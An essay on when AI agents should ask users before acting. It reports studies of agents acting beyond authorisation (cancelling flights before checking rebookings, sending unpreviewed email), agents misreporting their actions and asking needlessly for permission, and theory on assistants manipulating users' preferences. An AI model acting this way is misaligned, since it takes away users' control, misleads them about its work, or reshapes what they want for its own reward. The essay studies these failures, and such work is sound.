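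Suppose the flight agent needs a frequent-flyer number. Let *p* be the chance that the number is somewhere in the user's records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*pα*(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ]

If *p* is 0.6 and α is 0.5, this chance starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% after successive failed searches. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

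Wang and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent with nothing else to do depends on two numbers: how many searches should fail before it asks the user, and how many should fail before it stops searching while it waits for an answer. These can differ because the user may not reply immediately, and the agent can withdraw its question if a search succeeds during the wait.

In the example, the penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for each question the user answers. The user is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. Finding the number during the wait avoids a total penalty of 3, so another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. The agent should therefore keep looking until five searches have failed.

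When it should send the question depends on how much the notification disturbs the user.

| Cost of the interruption | Failed searches before asking |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If interruptions are only slightly disruptive, the agent should ask at once and keep searching. If they are very disruptive, it should search even longer than an agent that has already asked, because one more success could make the interruption unnecessary.

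An agent with other work to do can sometimes benefit from asking earlier. In a simplified case, one search settles whether the answer is in the records, and there is a 50% chance that it is. An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent that still has fares to compare should ask immediately, because the user can answer while it works. This raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it works better overall. A travel agent would therefore ask about seats at the start of a long job, not when it reaches the payment page.

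The model also shows why agents can't rank their own questions by urgency alone. In one example, task A is urgent, but its answer is 75% likely to be in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't there. If those are the only two tasks, the user should answer A first. If there is also a minor task C that only the user can resolve, the user should instead answer B while A's agent searches the records, since a successful search would leave the user free to deal with C.

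Finding the best order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its penalty averaged within 0.07% of the lowest possible and was 18–31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. But Wang and colleagues assume the agents know the relevant probabilities and the user's answers are always correct. A real personal agent would have to estimate the probabilities, and people sometimes give wrong answers.

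### How often agents ask, and what about

OpenAI already instructs its models to work out which of their actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and to check with the user where necessary. The instruction appears in the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). It is meant to prevent errors such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

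An agent can start comparing fares to Denver without knowing which seat the traveller wants, but it needs to know before paying extra for a particular one. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, included a guideline to "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. If the agent states an assumption before the action is final, the user has a chance to object.

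Tests suggest that agents seldom ask questions and often ask the wrong ones. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 74 web tasks in the words of four kinds of user, such as an expert in a hurry to get to the details or a retired person who leaves some of them out. The agents saw only the rewritten request, but they could ask the simulated user up to five questions. Nine models completed an average of 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when given the rewritten ones.

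In tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs with the rewritten requests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other agent did so in more than 5%. Agents asked more often when the task involved taking an action, from 3% of runs for Grok 4.6 to 54% for Astra. Many of those questions asked for confirmation from users who had said they wanted to review the result first.

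The nine models asked 609 questions in total:

| What the question was about | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Something the user had left out | 24% |
| Something the user had already said | 53% |
| Nothing the task required | 23% |

Requiring the agent to ask questions didn't help. When Li, Cao and colleagues made Astra ask at least one question before acting, it asked 2.4 on average and took 9.5 more steps per task. Its score on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

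The simulated users caused part of the problem, because they invented details in 78% of their answers. In one case an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so every run failed. Real people also give answers that don't fit what is available, but probably less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence that compulsory questions are futile than it is about how much good questions help.

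Most of the lost points had little to do with missing information. In 60% of the runs that scored lower than the original request, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Asking can't fix mistakes in carrying out clear instructions. Only 17% of these runs lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned.

### The limits nobody mentioned

Missing information is hardest to notice when the agent can finish without it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a folder or producing a report from a log. They removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints on what the agent may do. They then ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

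| Instructions | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal usually failed to finish. When they lacked the constraints, they finished as often as before but almost always broke one. The zero in the last row is a harsh score, since nobody had told the agents the rules. The row above it is fairer, because the instructions mentioned the limits but left their extent unclear, which gave the agents a reason to ask.

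Agents seldom asked for clarification. Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped by assuming that every agent that asked would then perform as well as with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the share of fully successful runs would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it would reach only 3.2%. The harness also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the incomplete instructions, they asked in 27% of runs with the harness NullClaw and in 9–11% with each of the other three.

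A request to "sort out Thursday" is so vague that an agent is likely to get stuck and ask what the traveller means. But if the request is "Book me the 9 a.m. to Denver on Thursday", the agent has a clear goal, and it won't learn while booking that the traveller's employer has a $250 limit. Because an agent can miss a limit like this without being confused, it would do better to check for a budget before every purchase, even when the request seems complete.

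### Cancelling first and checking afterwards

The order of actions also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure". The agent should check that the next flight has a window seat before cancelling anything. Some leading models cancelled first and then found no suitable seat, leaving the user with no flight and a message that the rebooking had failed.

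Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents know when to hold back. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should go ahead with one task but refuse or ask about the other, for instance because the instructions conflict or a tool has failed. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

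Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models were right on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they shouldn't. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the newer models now available check records much more carefully. But models that were better at doing tasks weren't reliably better at judging when to stop. Successive versions of Claude and Gemini improved at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

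The cost rule implies that agents should be more cautious when an action changes something than when they are only gathering information. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of the cases where acting would change something and 61.8% of those where the user wanted only information. When the warning appeared during a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output.

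Telling a model to be careful can make it ask for permission it already has. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated actions that an agent should have paused before taking and 24 that the user had explicitly approved. With no special instructions, GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 approved actions. When instructed to pause if information or permission was missing, it carried out one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from six to one. But GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models carried out more approved actions with the added instructions than without them.

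Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian got better results by moving the decision out of the agent's instructions. Their program intercepts each action just before it happens and looks for three problems, each of which needs a different response:

- If required information is missing, such as the date of a flight, the agent asks for that item.
- If the agent can't confirm something about the current situation, such as whether an earlier payment went through, it makes a limited number of checks and hands the matter to a person if they fail.
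- If the action would commit the user to something they haven't approved, the agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for permission.

A separate language model reads the conversation to judge whether the user has already given permission. With this check in place, the agents paused in 88–91% of the cases where they should have and carried out 75–92% of the approved actions. The sample of approved actions was small, at 24. The tests also covered only staff records and computer servers, where a designer can list in advance which actions need permission. A personal agent has a much wider range of tasks, but designers could start by listing payments, cancellations and sending messages.

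## How do people react when an agent does more than they wanted?

An agent that acts when it should have asked can annoy its user even if it does the job well. Users' reactions also affect what the agent learns, because some people correct it, some work around it and some stop checking what it does.

### A thermostat that mistook a visit for a habit

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the US to use machine learning. It recorded the temperature changes people made, built a schedule from them in about a week and then kept adjusting it. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports interviews with 23 people from 19 households that had bought a Nest. One person in each of ten of these households also kept a three-week diary of when people came and went, how they changed the thermostat settings and how they felt about it.

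Most participants liked the Nest, largely for its design and phone control, but they disagreed about its learning. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of those nine kept regular hours or a constant temperature. Eight said the learning didn't work well.

One of the eight had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The Nest treated this exception as a daily preference. He had been happy with it in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant had almost the opposite complaint, calling the Nest "arrogant" because it didn't stay at 75°F for even one evening.

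Users changed their behaviour to suit the Nest thermostat. One man found his first week of adjustments had produced a "crazy" schedule, so he erased it and from then on changed the temperature no more than three times a day. Another set the schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family. A third was working at home when the Nest registered the house as empty and let it heat up. He turned off the feature that detects an empty house, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours to make sure. A week later he found the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, but he left the feature off.

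Workarounds like these make an agent's record of preferences less reliable. If a man makes only the adjustments he is willing to teach the thermostat, its record may leave out many of the times he was too hot or too cold. Likewise, a traveller who has learned that one window request changes every later booking might stop asking for windows, and the agent's record would then show a consistent preference for the aisle.

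Yang and Newman recommended *exception flagging*, in which the device keeps learning from ordinary behaviour but users can mark an adjustment for it to ignore. For flights, this could be a "just this trip" button next to the seat selection. The button is easy to build, but people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception, and it isn't clear when a device should ask them to look back and label their choices.

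They also suggested explaining the system a little at a time while people are using it for something else, since few owners wanted to study how their thermostat learned. A booking agent could add one line to its confirmation, such as "Window seat for this flight; I'll go back to the aisle next time." A traveller who now prefers window seats can then correct the agent before the next booking.

The participants were mostly technically skilled and fairly affluent, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. The device was also much simpler than a current agent. It learned its schedule only from how people adjusted the temperature. An agent with access to a calendar might have had a record of the daughter's visit, but it would still have had to infer that the visit explained the change.

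### A year later

In *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi revisited nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they had installed the Nest. Most people now touched it only to change the temperature, and many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four households found that it wasn't doing what they had thought.

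One couple believed the Nest knew what temperature they liked at each time of day, but one of their two thermostats had no schedule. A man who had once walked past the sensor every hour later said he didn't need to "babysit" the device. He then found that it had been cooling his empty house to 80°F at weekends, although he normally let the house reach 85°F when he was out. He hadn't changed that setting since he installed the Nest. Another participant said she might start checking the Nest before leaving home, but quickly admitted that she wouldn't.

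None of these people had complained, because none of them knew. An agent that treats fewer corrections as a sign that it is becoming more accurate would have counted all four households as successes. Nine households are too few to show how common this is, but these households had paid $249 for a thermostat and had enjoyed checking it at first. People who were never interested in their agent's settings will probably check them even less often.

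### An email the user had asked for

The thermostat's owners objected to actions that came from a misunderstanding, but people may also object when an agent understands the request and carries it out competently. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) uses the term *delegation regret* for dissatisfaction with an agent that did the work adequately but acted beyond what the user would have authorised.

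In one study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw for five tasks in sessions of about 45 minutes. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

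| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still wanted it to stop before sending it because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

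That position is reasonable, because the student had agreed to send an email before it was written. Similarly, a traveller who says "Book me the 9 a.m. to Denver" has asked for a booking but hasn't seen the fare, the seat or the cancellation terms, and may expect to see them before the agent pays.

The scheduling task drew a milder form of the same reaction. The agent saved the schedule as a file in the student's folder, which surprised eight of the 20. One complained that it had created the file and "failed to mention" it. A one-line notice would have dealt with that complaint, since a user can delete an unwanted file in seconds. A notice would help much less if the agent had already emailed a professor.

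Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust mainly when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. They base this on the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval. However, the agent only identified the right file in that task and left the student to hand it in, so there was hardly anything to approve. The email task differed from the others in several ways, including its social consequences, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

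The email also had the lowest success rating, so students may have lost some trust because of how it was written. The writing doesn't explain their demand for approval as well, because that demand was significantly higher than for every other task and their written comments were about the missing preview.

The study has other limits typical of a small first study. The students all came from one department and did the tasks in the same order. They used a version of OpenClaw that, unlike many other agents, sends email without a preview. Pochampally and colleagues think that their results understate the problem, because less technical people may be more cautious and a real professor would matter more than a test account. But people's demand to approve emails could also fade with use, which the study couldn't test because each student dealt with only one email.

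None of the students refused to use OpenClaw again after the experience. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

### Complaints about acting and about asking

Users describe the same kind of problem online, along with its opposite. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It used a language model to find cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. The model found 6,623 such cases in 4,367 posts. The study sorted these cases into 23 kinds, six of which are shown in the table.

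| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
| --- | --- |
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Acting without asking accounts for 276 complaints and needless asking for 81. Nobody counted the tasks that went well or the pointless questions that users answered and forgot, so these figures don't show that agents overstep more than three times as often as they ask too much.

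People are also more likely to write about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 users posts when an agent acts without asking, but only one in 1,000 posts when an agent asks needlessly. The same reports would then represent 27,600 cases of overstepping and 81,000 needless questions, so needless questions would be about three times as common.

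The sample is also skewed because much of it comes from programming communities, where people use agents to edit code and seldom to book flights. When checked against human labels, the language model missed, on average, about a third of the failures of each kind.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents often. They first asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure that fit one of the 23 types the researchers were studying, and together they mentioned 14 of those types. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five types and said whether they had experienced them. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that responds to criticism with flattery or excessive apology, 13 said they had experienced this, though no participant had mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure. Across all 23 types,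 the number of reports on Reddit was unrelated to the number of participants who had experienced the failure.

The survey also measured how serious the failures seemed. Participants rated needless asking 1.93 out of 5 on average, one of the lowest scores. In one example, a programmer who has already given an agent permission to edit some files spends most of the session clicking through its requests for confirmation. Participants rated acting without asking as both more serious and harder to notice than the average failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, but the difference supports asking before a consequential step when the agent is unsure whether it has permission.

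Participants who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than those who only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. Perhaps they had learned that most failures are easy to repair. But the survey recruited frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience.

People can also rate a failure as minor even when fixing it takes a lot of work. One participant called a failure "slightly serious" after discarding all of the agent's changes and redoing the fix by hand. This person now gives agents explicit limits and inspects every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Among experienced users overall, the most common long-term response was to give agents new instructions. People whose agents had exceeded their authority also tended to restrict what the agents could do.

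### How much people say they would hand over

The complaints come from people who already use agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed a broader group of 289 US adults with some AI experience. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of their answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. The table shows the two areas where people were most willing to delegate and the one where they were least willing.

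| Area | The entire task | None of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | 25.3% | Not given |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

Communication's high position doesn't necessarily conflict with the students' reaction to the email, because the two studies asked different questions. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of the work the AI should do, and someone can want it to do nearly all of it but still want to make the final decision themselves. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another was happy for it to act autonomously as long as they could "approve and review major changes".

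Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and present it as a common preference, but their own count supports that less clearly. Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement described how the system should do the task. In 48% of the usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task or produce the result itself, but only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what it did. Some of the others may have assumed their approval would be needed.

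That 8.8% contrasts with the students, all of whom objected once an email had gone out without a preview. The groups and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that people often don't think to ask for a pause until an agent fails to give them one. If so, an agent can't wait for users to state this interaction preference. Its makers have to choose a sensible default, such as stopping before it sends or pays for something, and let users relax it later.

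People who trusted the AI one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted about half a point more automation. Those who had used AI for the same task before wanted a further 0.16 points. The survey can't show whether experience makes people more willing to delegate, since people who like delegating are also more likely to have tried it.

### When approval becomes automatic

There is some evidence that people relax their settings as they gain experience. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, a software vendor's summary of Anthropic research, reports that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions.

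Experienced users may use automatic approval more often because they have learned which tasks the agent handles well, or because they are tired of clicking "approve". People who liked the agent from the start are also more likely to reach 750 sessions. Still, most sessions by experienced users didn't use automatic approval. A greater worry is that some users who kept the prompts may no longer read them, which can't be determined by counting settings.

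A confirmation protects users only if they would notice something wrong. Pochampally and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-written data analyses, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes. They take this as a reason for agents to ask for approval before acting instead of relying on supervision afterwards. Asking first prevents some harm because the user can still say no, but a person who misses a flaw in a finished analysis could easily miss it in a preview too.

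Better explanations won't necessarily solve this. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their joint decisions more accurate. Designs that force people to think before accepting a recommendation can reduce this overreliance, but people find them less convenient. An agent booking a flight could ask the traveller to pick a seat before showing its own choice. That would be worth the effort for a long flight but tiresome for every weekly trip.

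The user also has to know what they are approving. Misreported actions made up 10.3% of the failures on Reddit, more than twice the share for acting without asking, and an approval based on a false summary means little. Mittal and colleagues note that checking an agent's raw logs is cumbersome, citing among other work *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents* (2025), in which people thought aloud while trying commercial agents. They suggest showing a dry run before an important task, and evidence such as screenshots or a short replay afterwards. A traveller could check a screenshot of the airline's booking page faster than a log, and trust it more than the agent's statement that it chose a window seat.

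Asking less often should help users pay attention to the requests that remain. As a made-up example, suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a month, and the user would want to refuse two of those requests. At 15 seconds each, reading them all carefully takes 25 minutes. If the agent asks only about the ten payments, cancellations and outgoing messages, and both bad requests are among them, reading takes two and a half minutes. The benefit depends on the designer choosing the right ten. Asking selectively fits with weighing the burden of each question against the harm of a mistake. It also fits the students' ratings, in which they wanted approval much less when the agent was only finding or comparing things.

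Pochampally and colleagues propose letting users set such rules by type of action. An agent might always ask before sending email, never ask before searching files, and ask once before saving a file and remember the answer. They warn that people given too many options may choose rules that are far too loose or too strict. It is also unclear how widely a remembered answer should apply, since permission to save one schedule doesn't obviously extend to every file in every folder.

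People's reactions may depend on who suggests loosening the rules. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Adam and colleagues (2024) in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, but could resist delegation that the system started. So if a user has approved 30 similar bookings, the agent could make the setting for booking without approval easy to find, or offer it once, but it shouldn't stop asking on its own.

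A user's request to be asked first is also useless if the agent forgets it. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an OpenClaw user, Yue, who asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but added "don't take action until I tell you to". The agent's memory system dropped that instruction. Forgetting that a traveller wants to approve every purchase is worse than forgetting that they like the aisle seat, because their approval is a safeguard against the agent's other mistakes. A separate check just before each action, like the one Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested, could still apply the rule if the agent forgot it.

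## Which instruction should win when a user's earlier and present wishes conflict?

Even an agent that remembers every instruction has to decide which to follow when two conflict. Usually the user has changed their mind, and the agent should follow the newer instruction. But people also give instructions to stop themselves from getting something they expect to ask for later. And sometimes a user wants something new because of how the agent has behaved.

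### A plain change of mind

If a traveller says "always get me an aisle seat" in March and "window seats from now on" in June, the agent should book window seats, because the traveller almost certainly never meant the March instruction to rule out a later change of mind. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that people who plan ahead normally want their later preferences to decide the matter. Someone who chooses tonight's dinner at breakfast is trying to predict what they'll feel like eating tonight. The March instruction was a similar prediction, which the traveller corrected in June.

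A newer instruction replaces an older one only if it is clear, meant to last and about the same thing. If a traveller set a $30 limit on seat fees in March, asking for window seats in June doesn't remove that limit.

### Rules people make against themselves

Suppose a user tells the agent on Sunday, "Don't let me order takeaway on weeknights," and on Tuesday evening asks it to order noodles. If the latest instruction always wins, the Sunday rule is pointless, because it only matters on weeknights when the user asks for takeaway.

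The wording helps the agent recognise such a rule. A user who says "always get me an aisle seat" is describing what to choose, while one who says "don't let me" expects to make a later request and wants the agent to resist it. Schelling gives the example of a hotel guest who knows they'll want to watch the late film, so they ask for a room without a television and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

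In the best-known case, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He tells the crew to ignore any later order to release him. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know whether to trust the earlier Ulysses or the later one.

One answer, which Schelling attributes to the philosopher Jon Elster, favors the "self" that plans ahead. That self tries to limit what the other can do, while the other thinks only about the present episode. Elster treats this difference as a reason to regard the planner as the authentic self. By this reasoning, a plan the user made on Sunday for Tuesday's meal would take priority over a request for noodles on Tuesday.

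According to Verbeek (2007), Elster also doubts that Ulysses could get home without limiting his options in advance, because people choose whatever they prefer at the time. An agent that places someone's food orders could limit their options in the same way, though less securely, since the user can still phone the restaurant. *Ulysses’ will* argues that using such outside constraints is a genuine form of self-control, even if it isn't willpower.

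Schelling gives two more reasons to favour the earlier rule. First, when a friend asks for help staying sober and later demands a drink, people usually feel that they owe something to the friend who asked for help, to whom they will have to explain themselves the next day. Second, he argues that freedom includes being able to bind oneself. The law lets people make enforceable promises to others but not to themselves, which Schelling sees as a gap.

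### Why the present person may still be right

Schelling nevertheless doubts that the earlier self should always win. In *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears his wound with a hot iron, although he begs them to stop. Schelling first thought this was an easy case because Ahab would be grateful afterwards, but he came to doubt that gratitude proves anything. The person who gives thanks is no longer in pain, just as the person who makes a rule about takeaway isn't hungry. People who discuss the problem calmly have the same bias. Schelling notes that he writes only when awake, so his writing leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed.

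The planner can also be the one who needs protection. Schelling mentions people with anorexia, and a friend shouldn't treat their strict control over food as a reason to help them eat less. An agent that enforced every rule about food could harm such a user.

Other problems arise even when the rule was sensible:

- The facts may change. Someone who has sworn off smoking may learn that they are terminally ill and see no reason to abstain.
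- An emergency may arise that the rule didn't foresee, as when a person who gave up their driving licence suddenly needs to drive.
- Somebody else may have pressed the user to make the rule. Schelling finds this objection the strongest, because employers, courts or spouses could demand "voluntary" restrictions once such restrictions were available.

Elster's asymmetry therefore gives the agent a reason to take the Sunday rule seriously, but not to enforce it against an adult who insists on having dinner. Refusing outright would achieve little, since the user could order the noodles on another app, but obeying at once wouldn't help the user keep the rule.

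### Delays, reminders and release conditions

Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) lists several ways in which people restrain themselves. They remove an option, make it more expensive, make it available only after a delay, or avoid finding out that it exists. An agent can do milder versions of each:

| Approach | What the agent does on Tuesday | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder | Repeats the Sunday rule and asks whether to go ahead | The user can tap "yes" without thinking |
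| Delay | Waits half an hour, then asks again | Dinner is late even if the user has a good reason |
| Release condition | Orders only in cases the user has approved, such as working past eight | The user can't foresee every good reason |
| Cost | Orders, but moves $10 into a fund the user has set up | A hungry user may gladly pay |
| Less temptation | Doesn't show takeaway offers on weeknights | It does nothing once the user asks |

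Delay has the longest history. Schelling points out that legislatures require more than one reading of a bill and that some offices issue marriage licences only in the daytime. Delays stop people from acting on an impulse that fades before the wait is over.

As a made-up example, suppose the user asks for takeaway on ten weeknights. On seven they would regret it the next day, and on three they have a good reason, such as a broken oven. An agent that always orders allows seven regretted meals, and one that always refuses blocks three justified ones. If five of the seven cravings pass within half an hour, an agent that waits that long before ordering allows only two regretted meals, though it delays the three justified meals. Waiting doesn't help if the user is still just as keen by then, as a hungry person may well be.

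The agent can avoid much of the difficulty by asking on Sunday, "If you ask for takeaway anyway, should I remind you, wait or refuse?" The answer shows how strict the user wants the rule to be. The user should also be able to cancel the rule, but perhaps not in the middle of a craving. Schelling suggests protecting people from hasty contracts by requiring them to ratify each one three times, with intervals in between. An agent could similarly let the user tighten a rule immediately but make them wait until the next morning to loosen it, except in emergencies.

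The time of the request matters too. If the user says on a Sunday afternoon that they no longer care about the rule, they are probably not acting on a craving. That is a plain change of mind, and the agent should drop the rule.

### Choosing on behalf of past and future selves

Some conflicts between earlier and later wishes come from a change in values rather than from temptation. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities. He would like to sign up now, and the decision would be binding, but he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. It's much less clear here than in cases of temptation that the younger Fernando should be able to overrule the older one.

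Pettigrew considers four ways to choose when values change:

- **Unchanging utility** looks for a deeper set of values that stays the same. A person who loves theme parks at 30 and hates them at 90 may have wanted to enjoy themselves all along.
- **Utility of utility** considers which values the person wants to have. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness but would like to care a little more about frivolity.
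- **One true utility** assumes that there is a correct set of values, against which the person's past and present values can be judged. Pettigrew finds this implausibly strong.
- **Aggregate utility**, which Pettigrew defends, combines the values of past, present and future selves in a weighted average.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short account of the last view, compares a person to a group whose members take turns making decisions. The present self has to give some weight to future selves, because its choices affect them. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. But these duties don't determine exactly how much weight each self should get.

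In the takeaway example, the answer depends on how much weight each self gets. Suppose the noodles are worth −4 to the Sunday self, +6 to the Tuesday self and −3 to the Wednesday self who wakes up regretting them. With equal weights, the average is about −0.3, so the user should skip the noodles. If the Tuesday self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average is +1.25, so the user should order them. If the other two always share the remaining weight equally, the user should order the noodles whenever the Tuesday self gets more than about 37%.

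The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to each self. Schelling doubts that anyone can compare selves in this way, even their own, although people have to decide as if they could.

Pettigrew's theory is about how a person should choose, not how an agent should choose for them. The present self may give its own values extra weight, and it has the power to decide until the next self takes over. An agent that set the weights itself and refused the noodles on that basis would be making a decision that none of the user's selves had delegated to it. The agent is more justified in following a rule the user made than in acting on its own estimate of what all the selves would want.

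### When the agent has changed what the user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case much like the takeaway rule. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

In their second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up happily eating fast food without guilt. Alice might have been horrified by this when she made the rule. If the assistant simply follows her latest wish, it benefits from having influenced what she wants.

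The standard mathematical model for training such systems can't represent this problem. In a Markov decision process, the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and moves to a new state, for which it receives a reward. The rule for calculating the reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function becomes R_θ, and the following expression gives the probability of what happens next:

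T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

An AI's actions can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best by every standard the person could come to hold.

In their example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or show him nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. His ratings add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. If showing nothing counts as zero, an AI that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will make him a conspiracy theorist.

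Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards the AI could follow instead of, or including, this one:

| Standard | How it judges the AI's actions | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | By the person's wishes at each moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | By the person's wishes at the end | It excuses any manipulation that wins the person over |
| Initial reward | By the person's wishes at the start | It can lock in old wishes |
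| Natural shifts | By the wishes the person would have developed without the AI | It can't aim for anything better, and may still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By present wishes, but the AI may not alter how they develop | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate result alone | It can reward clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
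| Privileged reward | By one set of wishes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous benefit ("ParetoUD") | Every wish the person could come to have must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | It often leaves only doing nothing |

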